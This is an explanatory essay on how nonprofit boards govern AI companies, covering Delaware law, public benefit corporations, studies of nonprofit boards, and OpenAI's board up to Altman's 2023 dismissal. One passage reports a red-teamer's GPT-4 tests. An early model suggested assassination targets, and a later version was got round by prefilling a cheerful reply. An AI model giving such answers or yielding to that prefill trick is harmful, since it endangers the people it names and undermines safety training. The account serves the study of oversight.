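# Nonprofit boards and the governance of major AI companies

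## What a board does and who can replace it

A nonprofit board governs an organisation without owners. In most companies, the shareholders choose the board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their boards differently. A nonprofit appoints the board of OpenAI's business, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees without a financial stake elect part of the board. Both arrangements rest on the idea that people other than investors should have a say, perhaps the last word, over a technology that could do great harm.

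Whether a nonprofit's directors can effectively oversee a major AI company depends partly on legal rules about who elects them, who can remove them, whom they owe duties to, and who can sue them.

### Directors' powers and duties

Most of the relevant law is Delaware's. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, as are 68.2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders have no right to run the company, and every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. The board sets long-term strategy, hires and fires senior executives, and approves major transactions, some of which also need the shareholders' consent.

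In practice, nearly all boards direct the company rather than manage it, meeting from time to time while the executives run it in between. No director can make the board's decisions alone. By default, a majority of the directors must attend a meeting and a majority of those present must agree, while a decision without a meeting needs every director's written consent. Directors also depend on information from others. The Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although *The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware, adds that directors should read such reports critically. So a board rarely uses its greatest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive controls much of the information the board would need to make that decision.

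Directors owe two fiduciary duties, care and loyalty. Care means making informed decisions. A court examining a decision will ask how long the directors had to consider it, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. It will step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then, the company's charter may free its directors from paying damages. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, however badly it turned out, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Some lawyers call this field "the law of director non-liability". Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* gives the example of a New York court that did not hold American Express's directors liable after they gave up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing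 reason.

Loyalty is the stricter duty, and a charter cannot waive liability for breaching it. Directors may not profit from an unfair deal with the company, exploit its secrets or take unreasonable steps to keep their seats. They must also try in good faith to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them.

A court is unlikely to penalise a director who misjudged how dangerous a product was if the director had read the board papers and had no stake in the outcome. The power to remove or penalise directors who do the job badly lies mostly with whoever elects the board.

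### Four legal forms

Besides the ordinary corporation and the nonprofit, two hybrids matter for AI companies. The first is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The second is a for-profit company of any legal type that a nonprofit controls.

| | Nonprofit | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | For-profit controlled by a nonprofit |
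|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | Usually the sitting directors | Shareholders | Shareholders | The nonprofit's board |
| Who can remove them? | Usually the other directors | Holders of most of the votes | Holders of most of the votes | The nonprofit's board |
| To whom or what do they owe duties? | The organisation and its charitable purpose | The corporation and its shareholders | The same, with a duty to balance profit, public benefit and those affected | Depends on the company's legal type and founding documents |
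| Who can sue? | The attorney general; members; rarely anyone else | Shareholders | Over the balance, only holders of 2% of the shares (or $2 million of a listed company's, if less) | The attorney general over the nonprofit's conduct; investors over the company's |
| Who receives the profit? | Nobody in control; it stays with the purpose | Shareholders | Shareholders | Investors and the nonprofit, as their agreements provide |

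In an ordinary corporation, holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, with or without cause. If the directors sit in classes whose terms end in different years, shareholders normally need cause. If one class of shares has the right to elect a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so founders or trustees can hold seats that are protected from other investors. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* quotes a Delaware ruling that directors' duty of loyalty requires them to aim for long-term value for stockholders and lets them consider other groups only as a means to that end. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, describe the rights to elect directors, make proposals and inspect the company's books as the core of modern corporate governance. Those rights exist to limit agency costs, the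 losses owners bear when managers run a business for their own benefit.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to do this. Delaware has no separate nonprofit code, as Proskauer's *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not-for-Profit Corporations* (2011) explains. A Delaware nonprofit is usually a nonstock corporation, with "members" in place of shareholders, and by default the members have the power to remove directors. But *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) notes that a Delaware charity's documents typically make the directors its members. It adds that where the documents are silent, the members are whoever elects the directors, which commonly means the incumbent directors. The power to remove directors therefore usually belongs to the directors themselves, as does the right to sue on the charity's behalf, which Delaware gives to members.

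A state's attorney general supervises charities and can sue to enforce their purpose. ProMarket notes that a charity cannot freely change its purpose, and the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An attorney general can enforce that duty or authorise a private party to bring a claim. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both matter for OpenAI. It is a Delaware corporation, so its internal affairs fall under that state alone, but it does much of its business and holds assets in California.

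Aprill and colleagues call Delaware "remarkably hands-off" with its nonprofits and doubt that regulators with depleted budgets can intervene effectively. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, also doubts that regulators have the political will. The federal tax authority is even less able to hold a charity to its particular mission, since it considers only whether the charity serves some valid exempt purpose.

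The PBC came out of a campaign by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies socially minded businesses and wanted something with more legal force than its own label. Delaware adopted the form in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not rank these three, and directors owe the affected people no enforceable duty. A decision satisfies the directors' duty to balance if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. At least every two years, the company must report its progress to shareholders, measured by standards its own board has adopted. It does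 not have to make the report public unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders who hold 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, may sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent, but the threshold is high for a very valuable private company. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), signed by legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, cites a valuation of $300 billion for OpenAI, which would put the threshold at $6 billion. The letter also objects that only the people with the strongest reason to demand more profit can sue. Shareholders do have that incentive, but the statute protects directors so broadly that a suit for either more profit or more public benefit would be hard to win, and a charity with a large enough shareholding could sue on behalf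 of the public benefit.

The corporate-law professors Engadget interviewed agreed that the PBC statutes do little to hold a company to its social purpose. Dammann, of the University of Texas, said a very broad purpose hardly constrains directors, because they can defend almost any decision as serving it. A mission to benefit all of humanity is about as broad as a purpose can be. Dorff, of the University of California, Los Angeles, added that much depends on the company's private documents, which can contain strong safeguards or almost none.

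That is especially true when a nonprofit controls the company. The nonprofit can hold most of the votes in a corporation, or it can act as general partner of a partnership or manager of a limited liability company, as OpenAI's nonprofit did from 2019. Partnership and company agreements are flexible, and OpenAI's put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A PBC's directors, by contrast, have the statutory duty to balance even when a charity has elected all of them. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, the Not for Private Gain campaigners warned that such directors would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one, and that a controlling shareholder's powers would not make up for this. There is also some doubt about the duties of the nonprofit's own board. Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, asks whether a tax-exempt parent must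 use its control in line with its charitable purpose or owes something to the other shareholders "who are in it for the money".

### Why a nonprofit appealed to AI founders

A nonprofit may earn any amount of profit, but it may not distribute that profit to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. The rule does not prohibit salaries, and Hwang and Lund remark that the managers of nonprofit businesses are typically highly paid.

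*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, is still the leading economic account of why anyone would want a rule that stops the people who control an organisation from keeping its profits. It starts from what Hansmann called contract failure, where customers cannot easily check what they are paying for. An emergency patient cannot shop around or judge the treatment, and the family of a nursing-home resident, or a donor whose money goes to strangers, is not much better placed. An owner who skimps on quality keeps the savings, and the customer may never find out. If the people in charge cannot keep the savings, they have less reason to skimp, so buyers and donors can reasonably trust the organisation with something they cannot check.

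The theory has critics. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, accepted a version of it for donors but argued that nonprofits with paying customers solve a different problem. Hwang and Lund point to nonprofit control of the brewer Carlsberg, the confectioner Hershey and the furniture seller IKEA, whose customers can judge what they are buying. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, on the ground that what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating is the wrong thing to compare. The nondistribution constraint is therefore some evidence about motive but does not guarantee good conduct.

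People who worried about advanced AI cared most about the developer's motive. Customers can tell whether a chatbot gives useful answers, but neither they nor the public can easily tell whether the developer cut its safety tests short to beat a rival, and the harm might fall on people who never bought anything. This extends Hansmann's argument from buyers and donors to everyone, but the same logic applies. If the reward for cutting corners is removed, people have more reason to trust what they cannot see. A nonprofit also suits a founder who does not entirely trust his future self. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), building on Hansmann, modelled an entrepreneur's choice to start a nonprofit as a way for founders to bind themselves.

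Not for Private Gain quotes OpenAI's founders explaining themselves in much these terms. In an email of May 2015, Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first and that the technology should belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", with startup-like pay for the staff if it worked. In its announcement that December, OpenAI promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In its charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI even promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans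 at most economically valuable work. The directors of an ordinary corporation, who must aim at long-term value for stockholders, would find a promise to assist a competitor very hard to keep.

A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, and OpenAI, which had raised $130.5 million in donations, concluded by 2019 that it would need billions. It therefore set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In such a company, investors may receive only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that goes to a charity.

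### Two questions about nonprofit control

Evidence that a nonprofit board knew too little, or lost a fight with its chief executive, does not settle whether nonprofit control is worse than the alternatives, though critics often treat it as if it did. A board that shareholders elect may know just as little about what happens in the laboratory and may want the profits more. To answer the question, we have to compare nonprofit boards with the boards that investors, founders or trustees actually choose, and look at what those boards did under pressure.

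The other question is whether nonprofit control fails only when nothing supports it. Not for Private Gain called for keeping the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI, but it also asked the attorneys general to ensure that the nonprofit's board had a majority with no financial interest, expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere and specific purpose can serve some of the functions of shareholders, because it gives managers a direction and motivates employees. If a nonprofit board with such support oversees a company well, the failure of a board without it is a reason to provide the support and only weak evidence against the nonprofit form.

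## The argument that nonprofit boards are badly equipped

Holden Karnofsky's essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* makes the fullest case against nonprofit boards. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and was serving on four other boards when he wrote it. He says more than half of his views came from dealing with the boards of organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. The essay is about nonprofits in general, most of which are far smaller than an AI company.

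### The ownership model

Karnofsky thinks that work goes best when one person "owns" it, and that an owner needs four things. Power means being able to make the decisions. Engagement means having the time and attention to make them well. Responsibility means that everyone agrees who deserves the credit or the blame, and accountability means that the owner suffers some consequence if the work goes badly. Someone with responsibility but no power can't do much, while someone with power who isn't paying attention, or has nothing to lose, can do a dreadful job with little to stop them. The chief executive of an ordinary company has all four, and hands smaller pieces of the work to managers on the same terms.

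A nonprofit board usually has three to ten members, and a majority of them has the power to fire the chief executive, dissolve the organisation or change the board's own membership.

Nonprofit directors have little involvement in the organizations they oversee. Most have other jobs, meet every few months and give the role a few hours a year, while the staff set much of the agenda. Karnofsky writes that directors "often know almost nothing about the organization they have complete power over".

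Responsibility is unclear in two ways. No particular director has the job of noticing trouble, so each can assume that another will. The board as a whole may also not know what it is responsible for. A company's directors know that they should increase its financial value, but a nonprofit's directors have only a mission statement to interpret. Karnofsky imagines a charity whose mission is to "help animals everywhere". One director might want it to help as many animals as possible, which probably means farm animals, while another might want it to continue its traditional work. They could then disagree about whether the chief executive was succeeding.

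Karnofsky thinks nonprofit directors have almost no accountability, because only the other directors can remove them. He concedes that shareholders don't pay much attention to their companies either. But shareholders have money at stake, and they make up for their inattention by electing representatives they can replace. A nonprofit's directors are also representatives, but they weren't elected by anyone.

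He adds that hardly anyone has worked out what a director is supposed to do. When he interviewed board candidates, most could not say how they would judge a chief executive or a fellow director, and asked him what he thought. The best book he found on the subject was about for-profit boards. Without a theory of the job, he says, most boards either interfere in everything or approve whatever the chief executive proposes.

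Karnofsky guesses that roughly half of what he says about nonprofit boards also applies to for-profit boards, though he has no experience of those. He attributes low engagement and unclear individual responsibility to both kinds. He gives no real examples, so a reader can't check his account against any actual board. In a footnote he adds that these weaknesses may have no fix and that there may be no better alternative. The essay draws on his experience of nonprofit boards and does not compare them with anything else in detail.

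### What the board is for

Karnofsky largely accepts a rule of thumb from the technology investor Reid Hoffman. At a green light, the chief executive makes the decisions and the board advises. At a red light, the directors know that they need a new chief executive. A yellow light means that they are unsure, and they should then agree on how long they will take to decide and what would settle the question, because a chief executive under indefinite suspicion can't run anything. Karnofsky thinks the board also has work to do at a green light. He gives it four duties that it should not leave to the chief executive:

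- Evaluate the chief executive. A nonprofit's chief executive can raise plenty of money while failing at the mission, and there are no unhappy shareholders to draw attention to it.
- Protect the board's own powers. Directors should look hard at any agreement that requires an outsider's permission for future decisions, and at any transfer of about a third or more of the organisation's valuable assets to a body they don't control.
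- Watch for risks and decisions that a later chief executive couldn't undo. His examples include a financial decision that raises the chance of running out of money by at least ten percentage points.
- Choose, review and remove directors. A chief executive who controls the board's membership is in effect choosing his own supervisors.

On everything else, directors should advise without interfering. The job is odd because a director may go along with decisions for years and then have to start a serious conflict.

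Karnofsky's main test of a director is therefore whether they would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would be good for the mission. A director can fail by staying loyal to a friend who should go or by picking a fight with someone who should stay. To pass, a director needs a clear view of the mission, some evidence about the chief executive from other sources, and enough independence to make trouble. Karnofsky complains that nonprofits instead recruit celebrities, fundraisers and specialists, though he makes an exception for expertise that directors need to evaluate the chief executive. That exception is large at an AI company, because the chief executive's most important decisions may depend on whether a new model is safe to release.

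Karnofsky also recommends some practical remedies. One director can act as a liaison who talks to employees in confidence. The board can schedule a session without the chief executive at every meeting, so that nobody has to reveal a complaint by asking for one. It can also divide up the work and review the chief executive regularly. He has seen most of these help, but he doesn't think they solve the problem. Employees often hesitate to be frank with a director even when the director promises anonymity.

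He says that how much of this is worth the effort depends on the worst thing that could happen if the board paid no attention. At a small charity, the worst may be that a modest budget gets wasted.

### Evidence from charities and universities

Economists had noticed the missing accountability long before. Fama and Jensen (1983) distinguished managing decisions (proposing them and carrying them out) from controlling them (approving and monitoring them). They argued that different people need to do these two jobs when managers don't bear the financial results of their own decisions. A listed company can have a board of managers and of experts whom the managers nominated because, as a last resort, an outsider can buy the shares or win the shareholders' votes and replace the board. Nobody can do that to a nonprofit, which Fama and Jensen used to explain why nonprofit boards contain few insiders,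 choose their own successors and consist largely of substantial donors who serve without pay. A director who keeps giving money or time shows other donors that he takes the job seriously.

On this account, a board protects itself from the managers by picking its own members, whereas Karnofsky sees this as the board's worst defect. Both views seem right, because the arrangement keeps the chief executive from packing the board but also leaves no one else able to correct it.

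Fama and Jensen also explained that university trustees oversee research they don't understand by relying on faculty senates, appointments committees and reviews by outside academics. Presidents and deans generally serve fixed terms and face a formal evaluation when a term ends. A board of amateurs can apparently supervise specialised work if other people give it independent judgements. However, the paper supports this theory with familiar examples and doesn't test statistically how well such boards perform. The theory also relies on donors to monitor the organisation, and a nonprofit can't count on that if its subsidiary raises capital from investors and earns revenue from customers.

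The best survey of what nonprofit boards actually do is Ostrower (2007), *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*. In 2005, Francie Ostrower of the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, sent a questionnaire to a random sample of American charities with at least $25,000 in annual receipts, and 5,115 replied, a response rate of 41 percent. The questionnaires went to chief executives, who are supervised by the boards they were describing, and Ostrower warns that their answers are probably too favourable.

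Even so, the figures are not very flattering. Among charities with a paid chief executive, 54 percent said the board was very active in evaluating that person, and 26 percent rated the board's evaluation work as only fair or poor. Across all the charities, 32 percent of boards were very active in monitoring programmes and 17 percent in monitoring their own performance. About a quarter did not check even once every two years whether the organisation was accomplishing its mission. Karnofsky's description fits a large minority of these boards, and perhaps half of them on some duties.

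Ostrower also found that directors were less active in financial oversight and in setting policy when the chief executive had a vote on the board. Boards of charities that recruited friends of existing directors were less active in every role except fundraising. These are correlations, and boards that are already passive may be more likely to give the chief executive a vote and fill seats with friends. But the findings fit Karnofsky's view that directors need some distance from the person they oversee.

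The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007) reported an objection from Dan Prives, a nonprofit finance expert, that nearly 85 percent of the charities spent less than $2 million a year. This is a little unfair to Ostrower, who made sure to include enough large charities and then weighted her results to match the whole population, which is mostly small ones. But the objection does matter for reading the averages, because the boards of larger charities were generally more active in internal work such as financial oversight and planning. Only about 2 percent of the population spent more than $40 million a year, and a company that needs billions is far outside that range, so the survey doesn't show that an AI company's board has a one-in-four chance of neglecting its mission. The findings about who sits on a board and how they got there may carry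 over better, since a chief executive can fill the board with friends at an organisation of any size.

### Do nonprofit boards dismiss poor executives?

Karnofsky's test concerns replacing the chief executive. *Turnover at the Top*, a study by Amanda Stewart and a co-author, found that American nonprofits with falling expenditure were more likely to change their executive. *Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives*, a press release from Stewart's university, NC State, gives the sample as 998 organisations and presents the result as an answer to critics who think nonprofits don't hold their executives accountable. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) objected that even a good executive can't always prevent a fall in funding, and that budget size is a questionable measure of effectiveness. An executive may also leave a shrinking organisation without pressure from the board.

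An older study suggests that some boards form their own opinions. *CEO turnover in rural northwest hospitals* covers 148 hospitals in four American states, where 85 chief executives left between 1987 and 1990. The departing executives said they had performed well, but board members at the same hospitals rated them much lower. Executives who had served less than four years often gave conflict with the board or the medical staff as a reason for leaving.

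Hospitals are the best-studied case, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals do much the same work and researchers can compare them. Nonprofit hospitals also resemble AI companies in that they rely on payments from customers and insurers. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025), a working paper with data on 2,003 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018, reports that donations make up only about 1 percent of revenue in its sample.

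Researchers disagree about whether nonprofit hospitals are slower than for-profit ones to replace a chief executive who loses money. Brickley and Van Horn (2002), in *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that turnover followed return on assets, and that the link appeared stronger at nonprofit hospitals than at for-profit ones. Bertrand, Hallock and Arnould (2005), in *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?*, followed about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996 and found that top executives left more often as insurers that tightly manage the cost of care expanded, mainly at the less profitable hospitals. Lewellen and colleagues, using later data, concluded that chief executives' pay and turnover respond less to performance at nonprofits than at for-profits. The findings may differ because of the periods studied or the way each team measured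 performance.

For an AI company, the findings about the mission matter more, and here the studies agree. Brickley and Van Horn found no evidence that nonprofit hospitals gave their chief executives explicit incentives to do altruistic work. Lewellen and colleagues found that pay rose with profits but was unrelated to the quality of care or the amount of charity care, and they report similar results for turnover. The boards had measures of quality available, because a federal agency compiles death rates, readmission rates and patients' opinions for each hospital. So a nonprofit's directors can have decent measures of its mission and still, as far as their decisions show, judge the chief executive mostly on money. The directors of an AI company have no comparable figures for whether its work benefits humanity.

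Lewellen and colleagues also compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with those of 14 listed for-profit systems. The figures on experience cover only some of these boards.

| | Nonprofit systems | For-profit systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directors | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Average number of directors who are employees but not executives | 1.19 | 0 |
| Outside directors who have worked in healthcare | 39% | 61% |
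| Outside directors who have worked in hospitals | 25% | 47% |
| Independent director's annual pay | Usually none | $270,000 (median) |
| Independent director's shares in the company | None | $594,000 (median) |

The for-profit directors know more about the business and have stronger reasons to pay attention, although their incentive is to watch the share price. It isn't clear that this difference harms patients. On an index that combines death rates, readmissions and patients' recommendations, nonprofit hospitals averaged 0.08 and for-profit hospitals −0.29, where higher is better. These are raw averages, so the nonprofit form may not have caused the better results, but they show that weaker oversight of managers can accompany better care, as Hansmann's theory of the softened profit motive would predict.

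In the same paper, Lewellen and colleagues found that hospital systems do take over nonprofit hospitals, and that chief executives and directors tend to leave afterwards. But these takeovers are less common than those of for-profits. Systems acquired 4.8 percent of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was about two percentage points lower. After poor financial results, a nonprofit was half as likely as a for-profit to change hands, and poor care made no difference. The paper attributes more than half of the gap in takeovers to strict state oversight. By reviewing these deals to protect a charity's assets, attorneys general may also protect the people who run it badly.

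Lewellen and her co-authors caution that their results may not hold for other nonprofits. Hospitals do routine work with known risks, while an AI developer's board would have to judge risks that nobody has yet measured well.

### Could funders or members provide the check?

One reader who replied to Karnofsky had served on about ten boards over sixteen years. This reader thought Karnofsky had described badly run boards rather than boards in general, and guessed that between 30 and 70 percent of boards fit the description. The reader added that bylaws can let other people remove directors, and that founders should write such a rule at the start because a sitting board seldom wants to give up control over its own seats. Karnofsky broadly agreed but called these suggestions partial remedies, and said he had no solid examples of how outside accountability works in practice.

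Other readers gave examples of boards with elected directors. One cited the national effective altruism associations in France, Norway and Germany, which promote using evidence to do the most good and whose members elect their boards every year or two. That reader admitted that ordinary members often know too little to judge a director and may vote for whoever is most charismatic. Another had served on the eight-seat board of a student housing co-operative. Friendly outside institutions filled two seats, the whole membership elected two, and each of the four houses elected one. Ostrower's survey gives elections some support. Boards were more active in financial oversight, planning and monitoring programmes where members elected at least one director, though organisations with interested members might have active boards anyway.

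The harder problem, as Karnofsky replied, is deciding who gets a vote. A housing co-operative can give votes to its residents, who see firsthand how well the building is run, but a developer that promises to benefit all of humanity has no comparable list of voters. Employees may own shares in the company, customers mainly want a better product, and giving the votes to investors would produce something close to an ordinary corporation. A board with several kinds of seats, like the co-operative's, would at least keep any one of these interests from controlling it.

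One reader objected to Karnofsky's claim that only the board can hold a chief executive to account, since the major funders of small organisations have enormous power over them and often investigate them thoroughly. That is probably true of a charity that depends on a few grants, but funders look after their own concerns. A retired management consultant described a government agency with more than a dozen grants from different sources. When a new director asked the staff who administered the grants for summaries of their work, many refused because their reports to the funders came first. The director could not get an overview of the agency, although each funder could see its own project.

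The largest funders of an AI company are investors who expect a return. They might well push out a chief executive whose recklessness threatened their money, but they would have much less reason to push out one who shortened safety tests to release a profitable model sooner. A nonprofit board is supposed to exist for the second case.

One reader doubted that directors have the power Karnofsky says they have. This reader wrote that directors can normally only advise, and that they have real power only briefly, when they have to choose a new chief executive. This is legally wrong, but there is some truth to it in practice. Another reader noted that many organisations begin as one person's mission and decline when that person leaves. If staff and investors would leave with a dismissed chief executive, as OpenAI's directors had to consider when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a director who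 applies Karnofsky's test honestly may conclude that the mission requires keeping someone she doesn't trust.

### The argument for an AI company

The argument, as applied to a company that builds advanced AI, has five premises and a conclusion. The brackets show whether each premise is about the nonprofit form itself or about support that a particular board happens to lack.

1. The mission is so vague that directors can't tell from it whether the chief executive is failing. (Mostly the nonprofit form.)
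2. Few directors can judge the technology for themselves. (Missing support.)
3. Most of what directors learn about the company comes through the chief executive. (Missing support.)
4. The board has no staff of its own to check what it hears. (Missing support.)
5. Nobody outside the board can replace directors who do the job badly. (The nonprofit form, unless the founding documents provide otherwise.)
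6. Therefore the board will often keep a chief executive whom it should replace, or replace one on poor evidence, and nobody will correct it.

The problems described in the second, third and fourth premises make each other worse. A director who can't interpret a safety test needs advice from someone who can, and if every such person reports to the chief executive, she can't get independent advice. But directors elected by shareholders would have the same trouble with a technology this new, so the problem isn't specific to nonprofits. A nonprofit could also hire its own experts and give them access to the company's engineers. The Not for Private Gain campaigners asked for a similar arrangement at OpenAI, and university trustees already manage with help of this kind. This arrangement probably wouldn't work perfectly, because Karnofsky found employees reluctant to speak freely to directors.

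Better support would help less with the problem of a vague mission. A company's directors can fall back on profit, a crude measure but one they can all understand. A nonprofit can partly compensate by adopting narrower commitments, such as tests a model must pass before release, and judging the chief executive by them. But the directors in the hospital studies had narrower measures and don't seem to have acted on them.

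The fifth premise is the hardest to answer. Even if the founding documents let members remove the directors, someone still has to choose members who know enough and don't stand to gain from the wrong decision. Attorneys general are a weak substitute. Lewellen and colleagues cite a 2004 count in which more than half of the states had fewer than four employees overseeing all their nonprofits. Shareholders could easily replace the directors, but they would bring back the profit motive that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit to avoid.

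## OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2019 to the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and took him back within five days. Journalists, lawyers and sworn witnesses have since produced an unusually full record of what powers the directors had, what they knew and why their decision didn't last.

### The 2019 structure

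The capped-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 became part of a chain of four legal entities. Aprill and colleagues traced who controlled each one.

| Entity | Legal type | Who controlled it | Who had a financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | Nonprofit corporation | Its own board | No owners |
| OpenAI GP LLC | Limited liability company | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| OpenAI LP | Limited partnership | OpenAI GP, as general partner | Investors and employees, with capped returns |
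| OpenAI LLC | Limited liability company | OpenAI GP, as manager | OpenAI LP (majority) and Microsoft (minority) |

The nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI GP, which made the decisions for both businesses. Investors could receive up to a hundred times their investment, with lower caps for later investors.

OpenAI warned investors in a large purple box at the start of their paperwork that its mission came first and that the partnership might never make a profit. The general partner could put all the cash back into research without owing the investors anything. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission took priority, even if they lost their whole stake. The agreement for OpenAI LLC, the entity Microsoft invested in, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once artificial general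 intelligence existed.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and later raised its total to $13.75 billion, much of it as cloud computing rather than cash. A startup's lead investor normally gets a board seat, but Microsoft had no seat and no vote, because OpenAI GP managed the entity Microsoft had invested in and only the nonprofit's board chose the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI kept Microsoft's role small to protect the mission from its largest investor. It also had a tax reason to keep control. A federal appeals court had held that if a charity enters a partnership and keeps control of it, the court will presume that the partnership mainly serves the charity's purpose.

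Sources disagree about what Microsoft owned. Aprill and colleagues put its share of OpenAI LLC at 49 percent. Fan and Nguyen write that, instead of ordinary equity, it had a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a certain part of its investment. Either way, the nonprofit's board could seriously harm Microsoft, because the board would decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft's licences did not cover anything from that point on.

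### The directors and what they knew

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. By Fan and Nguyen's count, only these last three were independent, so the board lacked the independent majority that OpenAI had promised.

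The board shrank from nine directors to six in 2023. Reid Hoffman, whose rule of thumb about green and red lights Karnofsky adopted, left in March because his investments might conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, a technology executive with close ties to Elon Musk, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, also left that year, and the remaining directors had not filled the three seats. These vacancies made the dismissal possible, since four votes are a majority of six directors but not of nine. Karnofsky, who criticized nonprofit boards, had earlier served on this one.

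An account by Nathan Labenz, whose video company Waymark was an early OpenAI customer, suggests that at least one director knew very little about the company's most important product. He gave the account on his podcast during the crisis and discussed it with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In 2022, OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-4, which it released the following March. He joined the "red team", a group of outsiders who look for dangerous behaviour, and worked on it almost continuously for two months. The first version he tested did whatever the user asked. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassination as a way to slow the technology and named people to target.

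OpenAI then gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse such requests. It refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible until Labenz wrote the first few words of a cheerful reply for it to continue. He asked the staff who ran the programme whether they had a plan to control this model and the next one. They said they did but couldn't describe it. Friends who knew the field advised him to approach a board member.

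Labenz expected to talk with the director roughly as an equal. The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good but hadn't tried it, and felt "confident" of getting access on request. Labenz urged the director to use the model and find out why the safety work seemed to be falling behind. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's staff removed Labenz from the programme because another tester had reported that he was discussing it with outsiders. The director told him that he had been "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would now stay inside the company.

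Labenz later came to view OpenAI much more favourably, after it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and far better safeguards than those he had tested. He decided that he had seen an early stage of the work. He warns that he may remember the conversation imperfectly, and he doubts that his complaint caused the dismissal a year later. He never named the director, who may have left the board before the dismissal. His story still illustrates a weakness in how the board got its information, because a director who heard a complaint about OpenAI's staff checked it with those staff and then stopped talking to the person who had complained.

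Former directors have described larger gaps in what the board was told. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that Zilis testified in 2026 that the board had been extremely concerned about ChatGPT being released without adequate communication to the directors. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. She complained of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and said senior managers had brought their own concerns to the board. She had been cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, but the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed.

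Altman also controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies with money from outsiders, including Microsoft. The fund was legally separate from OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen regard his control of the fund as a serious conflict of interest, although he had no financial interest in it and OpenAI had meant the arrangement to be temporary.

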